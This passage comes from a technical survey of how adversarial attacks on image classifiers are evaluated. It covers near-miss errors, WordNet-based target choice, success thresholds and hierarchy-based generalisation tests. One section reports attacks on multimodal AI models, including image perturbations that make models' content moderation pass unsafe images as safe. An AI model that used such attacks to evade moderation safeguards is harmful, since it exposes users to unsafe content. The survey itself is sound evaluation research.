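The two attacks gave nearly the same result, 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini-Wagner. The networks differed more, with a share of 86.8% for AlexNet and 55.6% for the transformer ViT-Base on photographs of organisms. Ozbulak and colleagues checked the images after every step and stopped once they had an adversarial example. This may have favoured wrong classes close to the correct one, because an image is likely to reach those first.

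They also measured how often the new class was in the same WordNet branch as the old one. These rates need correcting for branch size, because a larger branch contains more of the wrong classes. If all 999 wrong classes were equally likely, an image from a branch of $n$ classes would stay in it with probability $(n-1)/999$.

| Branch | Classes | Stayed in branch | Chance | Ratio to chance | Excess (points) |
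|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% | 1.7 | 37 |
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% | 2.2 | 49 |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 | 72 |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 2.7 | 21 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 | 66 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 43 | 50 |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% | 11 | 11 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The raw rate is highest in the two largest branches, but small branches have the highest rates relative to chance. The rate for felines, for example, is 43 times what chance would give. This ratio favours small branches, since the ratio for organisms could not exceed 2.4 even if every attacked organism stayed an organism. The excess over chance in percentage points is greatest for canines, and about the same for felines and organisms.

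Comparing branches of similar size avoids the problem. Attacked images of canines are mistaken for other canines far more often than devices are for other devices, and the same holds for felines compared with electronic equipment. The 12 classes that WordNet groups as mechanisms are mistaken for one another hardly more often than by chance, presumably because they share a function rather than an appearance. Near misses therefore occur mainly in branches whose members look alike. The chance rates are approximate, because networks predict some wrong classes much more often than others.

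The same data show how much near misses can inflate an attack's apparent success. Each canine photograph produced 21.3 transferred examples on average, and each device photograph 12.9, so canines seem much easier to attack. Removing the examples that stayed within the branch reverses the order, leaving 3.3 per canine photograph and 8.5 per device photograph.

### Counting only changes of meaning

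Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, propose not counting near misses as adversarial. Under their rule, an altered photograph of a mug is adversarial if the classifier labels it "turnip" but not if it labels it "cup".

They also had a practical reason for the rule, because they were testing Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose list of labels they didn't know. If the service labels a basenji "dog", it may have no label for that breed, and a test that requires an exact match would count the answer as an error even without an attack.

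Zhao and colleagues altered 400 photographs with three transfer attacks, using four public networks to compute the changes. One person then spent about 27 hours comparing the service's labels with the true classes. The service returns up to ten labels per image, and an untargeted attack counted as a success only if none of them was related to the true class.

| Images | Object detection: no related label | Label detection: no related label |
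|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31.5% | 9.8% |
| Strongest attack | 62.5% | 35.0% |

The first row is the baseline for the second. Nearly a third of the unaltered photographs already met the criterion for object detection, so the strongest attack raised the rate by about 31 percentage points, to 62.5%. For label detection, it raised the rate by about 25 points.

With a single judge, we also can't tell how much the result depends on that person's idea of "related". Zhao and colleagues show that this judgement can depend on what the image is for. The service labelled one attacked photograph of an espresso "tableware" and "dishware", which is wrong if the coffee matters but right if the cup does. They also imagine someone who alters bedroom photographs to hide that they show the inside of a home, in which case changing the label from "bedroom" to "living room" would achieve nothing.

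### Should a near miss count?

Researchers have objected to counting near misses as successful attacks almost since the first attacks on ImageNet. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) called mistaking one breed of sled dog for another an "uninteresting" misclassification and proposed aiming for the least likely class instead. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), a defence paper, reported ImageNet results only for targeted attacks because untargeted ones can merely confuse very similar classes. Ozbulak and colleagues regard many of their transferred examples as plausible misclassifications rather than adversarial successes.

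The opposing argument is that a robust network shouldn't change its answer at all. The network had identified the dog's breed correctly until a change too faint for a person to notice made it name another. The dog is the same, so the network has responded to something irrelevant, however similar the two breeds are. Mopuri and colleagues agree that all changes of answer count equally for robustness, although they write that the consequences differ in practice.

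Much of the disagreement disappears once a study specifies which wrong answers count. Let $H(c)$ be the set of answers that would count as a success for the attacker when the true class is $c$. The success rate is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat c_i^{\,\text{after}}\in H(c_i)\right].$$

For an untargeted attack, $H(c)$ contains every class except $c$. For a targeted attack, it contains one class, and for semantic confusion, it contains the classes whose WUP with $c$ is below the threshold. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) uses WordNet to divide ImageNet's classes into 11 groups and accepts only changes that move the prediction from one group to another.

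An attack succeeds more easily when more wrong classes count as success, so attacks and defences need different tests. Counting only a small set of classes supports a stronger claim about an attack, because near misses can't inflate the result, while counting a large set supports a stronger claim about a defence. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) draw this distinction in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They note that earlier advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet was about evaluating attacks, and that a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that also resists untargeted attacks.

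In that case, the choice between targeted and untargeted attacks made little difference. The defence's developers had reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attack. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps instead of the default 20, and the released model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, with 98.6% of images classified as the chosen target. Accuracy under untargeted attack was 0.1%. The developers said their figures came from other, unreleased models. For the released model, at least, confusion between similar classes can't explain the failure.

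#### What the threat model decides

The choice of $H(c)$ is part of the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a malware detector whose owner may care only about attacks that make a malicious program pass as harmless. A test of worst-case reliability doesn't assume an attacker with a particular goal, so there is less reason to ignore any change in the predicted class.

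Distance in WordNet can't determine which misclassifications should count as successful attacks. Two road signs are close in meaning, but mistaking one for the other could cause a crash, and a rule that ignores errors between similar classes would leave out that error. For this reason, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) count every misclassification in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, although two of them had proposed such a rule in 2022.

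Their choice also affects which attack looks best. A typographic attack adds a written word to an image, and Wang and colleagues found that picking words similar to the image raised the success rate by 21% over random words. They had expected this because the attack then only has to move the image to a neighbouring class. Some of the gain may therefore be near misses that the 2022 rule would exclude.

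If an evaluation counts only errors that are far from the true class in WordNet, the attack must aim for those errors. DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary, so running it and discarding the errors that land in closely related classes would make almost any network look safe. A real attacker who wanted a distant error would keep going past that boundary. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against attacks designed to defeat it, and the same applies when the definition of a successful attack is narrower.

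### Thresholds for models that answer in words

Similarity thresholds have become standard in attacks on multimodal models, mainly because these models answer in free text. The attacker usually picks a target image and alters another image until the model describes it as if it were the target. Two descriptions of the same scene rarely use the same words, so the researcher has to decide how similar they must be for the attack to count as a success.

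*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced two scores that later studies have adopted. The first measures how often the description matches at least one, more than half, or all of the keywords that people assigned to each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake". For the second, a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counts as success.

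*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) applies both scores to models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. The criteria can give very different success rates. On an older model, OpenAI's o3, the attack succeeded for 98% of images according to the language-model judge. At least one keyword matched for 91% of images, but all of them matched for only 23%.

A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. On the scale used by the judge in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a score of 0.3 to 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme but aren't highly similar. A score of 0.5 to 0.7 means that they have the same subject but differ in perspective or lack some details. Nie and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5.

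*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports the same attack at several thresholds:

| Model | Success at 0.3 | Success at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 7% |

At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-5 looks clearly more vulnerable than Gemini, but at 0.8 there is practically no difference. Human judges found attack success rates of 92%, 79% and 62% for the three models, close to the automatic results at 0.3. This supports the automatic judge's ratings, but it doesn't show that 0.3 is the right threshold for every purpose.

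Raising these thresholds makes it harder for an attack to succeed, because the description must be closer to the target, whereas raising the WUP threshold makes it easier, because more near misses count as real errors. Mopuri and colleagues suggest extending their measure to targeted attacks by accepting classes similar to the target, but the inequality in their printed formula is reversed, so it gives a 1 to classes that are not similar.

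Similarity to the target also doesn't show whether the original content has disappeared. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, most models' descriptions included sheep, but often in a truck, a trailer or a boat. A description unrelated to either image counts as a failure in a targeted test, although it would count as a success in an untargeted one.

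To make their results less dependent on a single threshold, Nie and colleagues also report the average similarity and plot the success rates of their attack and another at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Their attack has the higher success rate over most of that range, though many of the success rates approach zero at the strictest thresholds.

The content moderation tests needed no similarity threshold because the harmful answer is obvious. An attack succeeds if the model judges an unsafe image to be safe. On average across four kinds of unsafe content, the attack cut the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%.

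## Choosing target classes and hierarchy-aware attacks

A targeted attack avoids most of the argument over whether near misses count, because only one wrong class counts as a success. But the choice of that class can greatly affect the success rate. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), one attack on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 succeeded 95% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 15% of the time when it was "road". The paper attributes this to some classes depending on features, such as colours, that a faint alteration can't easily imitate. The same attack on a vision transformer succeeded 93% of the time when the target was "road", so the difficulty of a target also depends on the network.

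Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish three cases for the target class. In the average case, the target is a random wrong class. For the best and worst cases, the researcher attacks every wrong class and reports the easiest or the hardest one, respectively. On ImageNet this would take 999 attacks per image, so Carlini and Wagner instead tried 100 random targets, which had only about a 10% chance of including the hardest class. Most other ways of picking a target are attempts to guess the easiest or hardest class without running all the attacks.

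### Ways of picking a target

| Target class | Same targets if repeated? | Can a person explain the choice? | Same targets for every network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Only if saved | There is nothing to explain | Only if saved |
| Second most likely, according to the network | Yes, on the same network | Often | No |
| Least likely, according to the network | Yes, on the same network | Rarely | No |
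| Nearest or furthest in the network's weights | Yes, on the same network | Sometimes | No |
| Nearest or furthest in WordNet | Yes, if there is a rule for ties | Yes, from the shared ancestor | Yes |
| Nearest or furthest in text embeddings | Yes, with the same language model | Roughly | Yes |

Random targets are simple and fair on average, but *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) warns that they make results fluctuate, because it is easier to make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog than for an aeroplane. Two papers that draw different random targets may therefore report different success rates for the same attack.

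The probabilities a network assigns to classes are a good guide to how hard each class is to target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) compared three kinds of target on 100 images. The attack needed an average of 1.02 queries to the network for the second most likely class, 1.64 for the targets supplied with the test images, and 2.20 for the least likely class. It was strong enough that success rates barely differed (100%, 100% and 97%), so the difference in difficulty showed mainly in the number of queries.

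Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, object to choosing target classes by the network's probabilities because these change from image to image. The least likely class for a photograph may depend on its background or on a second object, and it is hard to explain why the network ranked that class last. Another network will also rank a different class last. These drawbacks are serious when comparing networks, but they matter much less when looking for the weak points of a single network, where its own probabilities are probably the better choice.

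### Building a target table

The alternative is to choose the targets once, before any attack, and keep them in a table. For each class $c$, the table holds a nearest and a furthest class:

$$t^{+}(c)=\arg\max_{k\neq c}\,\text{WUP}(c,k), \qquad t^{-}(c)=\arg\min_{k\neq c}\,\text{WUP}(c,k).$$

Every image of class $c$ then gets the same two targets, regardless of the network or attack. Any other similarity measure can replace WUP in the formula.

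Filus and Domańska (2024) introduced this approach in *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of neural networks*. They took the most and least similar classes either from WordNet or from the cosines between a network's class templates. Their institute posted the code as *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of deep networks* (iitis, 2023), with separate notebooks for path similarity, WUP and network weights. A similarity table computed from the weights shows how one network arranges its classes, but each network needs its own table, so the tests differ between networks.

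WordNet similarities between classes are the same for every network, but many of them are tied. The golden retriever has the same WUP, 17/18, with the four other retrievers in ImageNet-1K. A program that picks the class with the highest WUP will return whichever of the four comes first in its list, so the order of the classes affects the test.

Choosing the furthest classes creates a worse problem. WordNet treats a few ImageNet classes, such as the traffic light, as forms of communication, which are abstractions, so they share only the root "entity" with a dog or a truck. With the root at level 1 and the golden retriever at level 18, their similarity to the retriever is $2/(18+d)$, where $d$ is the level of the communication class. The deepest of them is therefore the least similar. The same holds for nearly every other animal and artifact, because replacing 18 with another level doesn't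 change which $d$ gives the lowest value. Applied literally, the formula gives almost the whole dataset the same target, or the same few tied targets. A test with the "furthest" classes may then mostly measure how hard it is to reach that one class, and the results for "road" and "bicycle" show how much this difficulty can vary between classes.

It is safer to draw the far target at random from, say, the 50 least similar classes, and to limit how often any class can be used. The near target can be drawn from the classes tied for most similar. The researcher should save the resulting table of targets and repeat the test with a few other tables drawn the same way.

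### Does WordNet predict which targets are hard?

Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, looked at every combination of source and target class on CIFAR-10. Their attack draws a few lines or curves, called scratches, on the image. It tries a set of scratches, varies the ones that work best and repeats, using only the network's output probabilities. They measured difficulty by the average number of queries a successful attack needed.

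| From | To | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat | 677 |
| Ship | Plane | 704 |
| Bird | Plane | 889 |
| Truck | Car | 1,400 |
| Plane | Ship | 3,157 |
| Car | Deer | 6,393 |

Related classes usually took fewer queries to reach. The published counts average about 2,000 queries when source and target are both animals or both vehicles, and about 3,500 when they are not. So even WordNet's broadest divisions help predict how many queries an attack needs.

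Jere and colleagues concluded from the exceptions that a simple tree like WordNet is not enough. Birds and planes are far apart in WordNet, but both appear against the sky, and turning one into the other took few queries. Going from plane to ship took more than four times as many queries as going from ship to plane, a difference that no symmetric similarity measure can predict. Some target classes were hard to reach from almost any starting class, with an average of 4,222 queries for "ship" against 1,970 for "car". Results for individual pairs are less certain than these averages, because the 500 images covered 90 pairs, with only five or six images each.

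### Targets from WordNet and from language models

Filus and Cruz-Duarte wanted to avoid WordNet's tied similarity scores and the work of matching classes to synsets. They compared WUP with embeddings of the class names from three models: BERT and TinyLLAMA, which were trained only on text, and CLIP. They used each method to choose a nearest and a furthest target for every class. They then attacked three convolutional networks, EfficientNetV2-B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, using images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks.

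Three of the five attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The fourth, the momentum iterative method (MIM), takes repeated steps like PGD but carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The fifth, SPSA, has no access to the network's weights and estimates a direction from the network's responses to small random changes to the image.

The measure was the targeted success rate, which for target $t_i$ should be

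$$\text{TSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat c_i^{\,\text{after}}=t_i\right].$$

The paper's formula has $\neq$ where it should have $=$, which would give a perfect score to an attack that never reached its target. The reported results only make sense with $=$, so the mistake seems to be only in the formula.

Averaged over all attacks and networks, the attack success rate was 0.56 for near targets and 0.44 for far ones with targets chosen using WordNet. The rates were 0.55 and 0.39 with CLIP, 0.48 and 0.41 with BERT, and 0.46 and 0.40 with TinyLLAMA. Filus and Cruz-Duarte conclude that WordNet and CLIP are about equally good for finding easy targets, and that the language models are better than WordNet for finding hard ones.

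These averages combine very different attacks. The next table averages their results over the three networks but keeps the attacks separate:

| Attack | WordNet, near | WordNet, far | CLIP, near | CLIP, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| SPSA | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| MIM | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

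PGD reached almost every target, near or far, as did MIM with WordNet targets, so these results can't be used to tell which targets are harder. The other three attacks succeeded much more often on near targets. On EfficientNetV2-B0, for example, Carlini-Wagner's success rate with WordNet was 0.30 for near targets and 0.04 for far ones. Averaged over the three attacks, the rates for near and far targets were 0.27 and 0.07 with WordNet and 0.26 and 0.01 with CLIP. With WordNet, near targets were therefore reached about four times as often as far ones, compared with 1.3 times as often across all five attacks.

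Success rates near zero have the same defect. FGSM and SPSA almost never reached CLIP's far targets, so they couldn't have shown whether another list was even harder. A better test would adjust the strength of each attack until it succeeds on a reasonable share of images, or measure the number of queries or the size of the change needed to succeed.

The fooling rate doesn't measure how often an attack reaches its target class. With far targets chosen using WordNet, FGSM changed the prediction on 88% to 94% of images but produced the target class on only 2% to 4%.

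On EfficientNetV2-B0, the Carlini-Wagner attack with near targets had a higher targeted success rate (0.30) than fooling rate (0.29). This can only happen if the network had already assigned some images to the target class before the attack, which is likely with near targets. The test should therefore subtract the rate at which the network assigns unaltered images to the target class, or start from images that the network classifies correctly.

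It is also unclear how far the differences between sources reflect meaning. Filus and Cruz-Duarte count a source as better at finding far targets if attacks reach its targets less often. But a source could do well on this measure if its targets were mostly the same few classes that are hard to reach from any class. CLIP's targets may partly reflect appearance, because it learned from images as well as text. Filus and Cruz-Duarte also did not compare these targets with random ones, so we can't tell whether the furthest classes are harder to reach than average.

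### The Dissimilarity Metric

When an attack misses its target, it may still have moved the prediction a long way. To measure this, Filus and Cruz-Duarte use the Dissimilarity Metric (DM), which Filus and Domańska (2023), in *NetSat*, introduced along with an attack of that name. For each image, one ranks the other 999 classes by the cosine between their templates and the template of the true class, and finds the position of the new prediction. If $r_i$ is that position, with zero for a correct answer, the metric is essentially

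$$\text{DM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{999}.$$

It is 0 if every answer is right, about 0.001 if every answer is the most similar wrong class, and 1 if every answer is the least similar.

The code's documentation, from iitis, describes this as a measure of semantic damage, but the ranking comes from the attacked network's own weights. If a network has learned that mushrooms resemble coral reefs, the metric counts confusing the two as a small error. Two networks can therefore make identical mistakes and get different scores, so the metric is a poor way to compare them.

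After attacks with near targets, the average was 0.12 for WordNet, 0.13 for CLIP, 0.19 for BERT and 0.22 for TinyLLAMA. So WordNet's and CLIP's measures of class similarity match the networks' own better than those of the two text-only models do. With far targets, the averages for the four sources were nearly equal, ranging from 0.29 for WordNet to 0.31 for CLIP.

Those averages include many failed attacks, which pull the metric towards zero. The metric's lowest value for a far target was 0.012, with CLIP. Filus and Cruz-Duarte take the low values as a sign that predictions can stay close to the true class, but the weakest attack with CLIP's far targets changed only about 1% of predictions.

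The highest values are more informative. Where PGD hit the target on every image, the metric is the average rank of the targets in the network's own ordering. For WordNet's far targets it never exceeded 0.49, while a class picked at random would average 0.50. So by the networks' own ordering, the class that WordNet puts furthest away was on average no further than a random one. CLIP's far targets did slightly better, with a maximum of 0.57. Neither maximum is close to 1, the score for a true worst case.

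Filus and Cruz-Duarte also calculated the metric between each class and its target, without images or attacks. They got much the same ranking of sources as with attacks, and they suggest using this calculation to check in advance how well a list of targets suits a network. The check takes little computation and is worth doing, but part of the agreement between the two rankings is automatic, because after a successful targeted attack the prediction is the target.

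### Aiming outside a group of classes

An attacker who wants a serious error rarely needs the classifier to predict one particular class. For a robustness test, it may be enough to check whether the attack can stop the classifier from labelling a picture of a cat as any kind of cat. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) defines a hierarchical adversarial example as one whose new class belongs to a different broad group from the original.

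Ordinary untargeted attacks are bad at finding errors that fall outside the correct group of classes. On CIFAR-100, 37% of an ordinary network's errors under PGD stayed within the correct group of five classes, compared with 4% expected from random errors. The share was similar on unaltered images, at 34%. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a targeted attack towards each class outside the group in turn until one succeeded.

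This is thorough but slow. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, speeded it up by starting with the outside classes to which the network gives the highest scores. They measured how often the prediction stayed in the right group, for ordinary networks and for "hardened" ones, which had trained on attacked images:

| Attack | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, hardened | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, hardened |
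|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 76.5% | 81.7% | 64.2% |
| Untargeted | 26.5% | 43.1% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Aimed outside the group | 0.0% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 21.5% |

The hardened CIFAR-100 network places 43% of images in the correct group under the untargeted attack, but only 26% under an attack that tries to move images out of their group. The gap is smaller on ImageNet because its groups contain fewer than two classes on average, so most errors fall outside the correct group even when the attack is untargeted.

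The order of targets matters mainly for speed. For the hardened ImageNet network, trying only the five highest-scoring outside classes took 9 minutes and left 21.9% of images in the right group, while trying all of them took about 25 hours and left 20.6%. The network's scores are therefore an efficient way to find the outside class that an image can most easily be pushed into, though they would make a poor fixed table of targets.

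### Near, far and higher-level errors

A hierarchy with more levels allows finer control. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, designed three attacks for iNaturalist-H, the version of iNaturalist 2019 that Bertinetto and colleagues had used. All three are versions of PGD with a different loss. The first two restrict the softmax to a set $S$ of classes:

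$$L_S=-\log\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{s_k}},$$

where $c$ is the true class. The near attack (LHA) includes only classes whose lowest common ancestor with $c$ is at height $h$ or below. The far attack (GHA) includes $c$ and the classes at height $h$ or above. The third, the node attack (NHA), gives each group at height $h$ the score of its highest-scoring member and then attacks the groups as if they were classes.

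The tabby photograph shows how the far attack and the node attack differ. Its scores were 5 for "tabby", 4 for "tiger cat" and 1 for "tiger". The far attack leaves "tiger cat" out of the sum, so it pushes "tabby" down and "tiger" up. Nothing pushes "tiger cat" down, so it may well become the prediction. The restriction applies to the loss and doesn't guarantee a distant error. The node attack treats "tabby" and "tiger cat" as one group of house cats. As soon as "tabby" falls below "tiger cat", the attack starts pushing "tiger cat" down as well.

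Jeanneret and colleagues tested the attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on attacked images. The near attack lowered accuracy about as much as ordinary PGD, and very slightly more at two heights. The far attack produced more distant errors but fewer of them. The node attack succeeded least often, but its errors were the most severe, between 0.86 and 1.67 levels further from the true class than PGD's. An attacker on this dataset therefore has to choose between causing more errors and causing more severe ones.

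These figures count only images that the attack flipped. This matters because the standard network was right on only 29.6% of images before any attack and 11.1% under PGD, so nearly four fifths of its errors under attack were already there. An average over all errors therefore hardly changes under attack, and it was 3.25 both before and after.

They also proposed a defence in which the network first learns a few broad groups, then progressively finer ones. Each new class starts from its parent's template. Against the three hierarchical attacks, the defence raised accuracy by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points on average and made the errors 0.16 to 0.18 levels milder.

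The gain in robustness may come mostly from higher accuracy on unattacked images. In a comparison with matched settings, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 34.1% without an attack and from 11.1% to 12.2% under PGD, while the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell from 37% to 36%. In another comparison that share rose, from 39% to 41% at the smallest limit on pixel changes and from 22% to 26% at the largest, but the networks with the new method had also trained longer on each batch of attacked images.

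### Counting only predictions that leave a WordNet category

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that generate a new picture from a written description instead of altering a photograph. This gives the attacker so much freedom that it is too easy to make a classifier choose a closely related wrong class, such as "tiger shark" for a picture of a great white shark.

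Hu and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class to a broader WordNet category. They manually removed ancestors that were too general, took the lowest remaining ancestor on each path as a candidate, and dropped any candidate that lay below another. The image generator gets a description such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", and the attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts a class that is not a boat.

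A generated picture might fool the classifier simply because it is a bad picture of a canoe. To guard against this, each method also has to produce a harmless version of the same picture. The success rate covers only cases in which the classifier gets the harmless version right. The table gives average success against a range of classifiers, when the attacker used a ConvNeXt network to compute the pictures:

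| Method | Any other class counts | Only leaving the category counts |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 44.9% | 46.4% |
| AdvDiff | 44.4% | 3.2% |
| SD-NAE | 67.3% | 36.1% |
| VENOM | 44.6% | 45.0% |
| InSUR (Hu and colleagues) | 75.8% | 57.4% |

Under the stricter criterion, SD-NAE and VENOM swap places and AdvDiff's score falls to nearly zero. Two methods score slightly higher, which is possible because the two columns come from separate tests with different pictures. In the stricter test, the descriptions name the category and the attacks aim for a class outside it. The difference between the columns therefore isn't a count of near misses.

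InSUR doesn't do better in every setting. When the attacker used a ResNet-50 with an added technique called DeCoWa, MI-FGSM moved the classifier's answer out of the original category in 63.7% of cases, compared with 57.4% for InSUR. But MI-FGSM's pictures differed from their harmless versions about four times as much, on a standard measure of visible difference. The categories also depend on judgement, since people decided which ancestors were too general. If the category were "vehicle" instead of "boat", changing the classifier's answer from canoe to truck would no longer count as a success.

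### What to report

A reader can check and repeat a test of this kind if the report on it includes:

- the WordNet version, the synset for each class and the similarity formula, or the language model and the exact text it received;
- the full table of targets, the rule for ties, and how often each class serves as a target;
- the source of any similarity based on weights, and whether each network had its own table;
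- whether the network classified all the starting images correctly, and how often it already gave the target class before the attack;
- the pixel limit, the number of steps and the stopping rule for each attack;
- separate results for every attack and network, at strengths where success is neither close to zero nor close to 100%;
- the same test with several sets of random targets;
- both the fooling rate and the targeted success rate, with the classes in which missed attacks ended up;
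- for tests based on broader categories, the complete list of categories, the rate at which unaltered images already fall outside them, and whether the attack was aiming to leave them.

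## Building generalisation tests from the hierarchy

Researchers can also use the hierarchy to build tests from unaltered photographs, by choosing how closely the test classes are related to the training classes.

### New kinds of a familiar category

A network that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers should recognise a Dalmatian as a dog. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) builds four tests of this ability from ImageNet-1K. Each test merges ImageNet classes into broader categories and randomly splits the classes in each category into two halves. The network trains on one half, with only the category as the label, and is tested on the other. In one test, the network learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears, then has to recognise polar bears and brown bears as bears.

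WordNet's hierarchy was unsuitable for defining the categories without changes. Some of its concepts describe a function, so an umbrella and a roof both count as a "covering" although they look nothing alike. The branch below "dog" is 25 times as large as the one below "cat", so cutting the hierarchy at a fixed depth gives categories of very different breadth. Categories also overlap because concepts can have several parents. For example, "covering" and "commodity" have 49 ImageNet classes in common.

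Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract concepts and attached their children elsewhere, collapsed unnecessary levels, and inserted dummy levels to put "dog", "cat" and "flower" at the same depth. They also removed classes that did not fit anywhere. In the edited hierarchy, every concept has one parent.

An experiment tested whether the categories made visual sense to people. Participants saw 20 photographs from each of two unnamed categories, then sorted 12 new ones. They did only slightly worse on kinds they had not seen than on kinds they had, and in two of the four tests the difference was within the margin of error. They also did better with these categories than with categories taken from unedited WordNet.

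The networks' accuracy fell much further. The table shows a ResNet-50 that had to choose among all the categories:

| Test | Classes per category (training + test) | Seen kinds | Unseen kinds | Unseen kinds, final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10 + 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 4 + 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 2 + 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 2 + 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

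The number in each name is the number of categories. The tests differ in both this number and the amount of training data, so the rows don't show whether objects are harder than animals.

For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues kept the network's features and retrained only the final layer, on photographs of the previously unseen kinds. This recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy. The features therefore already contained much of the information needed to recognise a polar bear as a bear, but the final layer had learned to use only what separated the seen kinds.

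Sorting images into two categories is much easier than choosing among 13 or more, so a fair comparison with people requires testing the networks on pairs too. On pairs, the best network did better than people on kinds seen in training and worse on unseen kinds. But most of the people had presumably seen a polar bear before, an advantage that hiding the category names couldn't remove.

Closeness in the edited hierarchy also predicted how well a network would generalise. When Santurkar and colleagues put the unseen kinds in different sub-branches from the seen ones, accuracy on the unseen kinds was much lower than with a random split. Training methods meant to make networks more robust helped little. Training on images altered to fool the network, or on images with random blocks erased, raised the share of accuracy that networks kept on unseen kinds by at most a few percentage points. Training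 on images with altered textures, which pushes a network to rely on shape, reduced accuracy on unseen kinds. On Living-17, a ResNet-18's accuracy on them fell from 58% to 44%.

### Classes the network should reject

In the BREEDS tests, a correct answer is always available. In open-set recognition, some test photographs belong to none of the known classes, and the classifier has to notice. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, created the Semantic Shift Benchmark for this task. Its largest part uses the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as the known ones. The unknown ones come from a cleaned-up version of the full ImageNet with about 11,000 classes. For each candidate class $u$, Vaze and colleagues added up its path lengths to all the known classes:

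$$D(u)=\sum_{c=1}^{1000}\text{len}(u,c).$$

They sorted the candidates by this total and picked 1,000 distant classes for an "easy" test and 1,000 close ones for a "hard" test. Each test has 50,000 photographs.

The simplest way to reject an image is to call it unknown if its highest class score $s_c$ before the softmax is low. This works better than using the highest probability, because unknown images tend to produce weaker features and so lower scores overall, and the softmax removes much of that difference.

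The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random known image gets a higher score than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 50%. A ResNet-50 reached 78.7% on the easy test and 72.8% on the hard one. ARPL+, a more elaborate method that learns a representation of "not this class" for every class, reached 79.3% and 74.0%. Both methods scored five to six points lower on the hard test, about ten times the effect of raising the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000. Unknown classes are therefore harder to reject when they are close to the known classes in WordNet.

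The true effect of closeness may be larger, because total path length is a crude measure of it. On the paths used earlier, the garbage truck is 22 links from the golden retriever but 14 from the coral reef. A new breed of dog would be close to 118 known classes and far from nearly 900 others. Its total path length could therefore exceed that of a new kind of reef, and the benchmark would then rank the breed as easier to reject. Using the distance to the nearest known class would avoid this problem.

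For birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues used labelled attributes, such as the shape of a bird's bill, instead of WordNet. The gap between easy and hard was wider than on ImageNet, at 9.0 points for birds and 8.4 for aircraft with the simple method. These datasets also differ from ImageNet in other ways, so the attributes may not be the reason.

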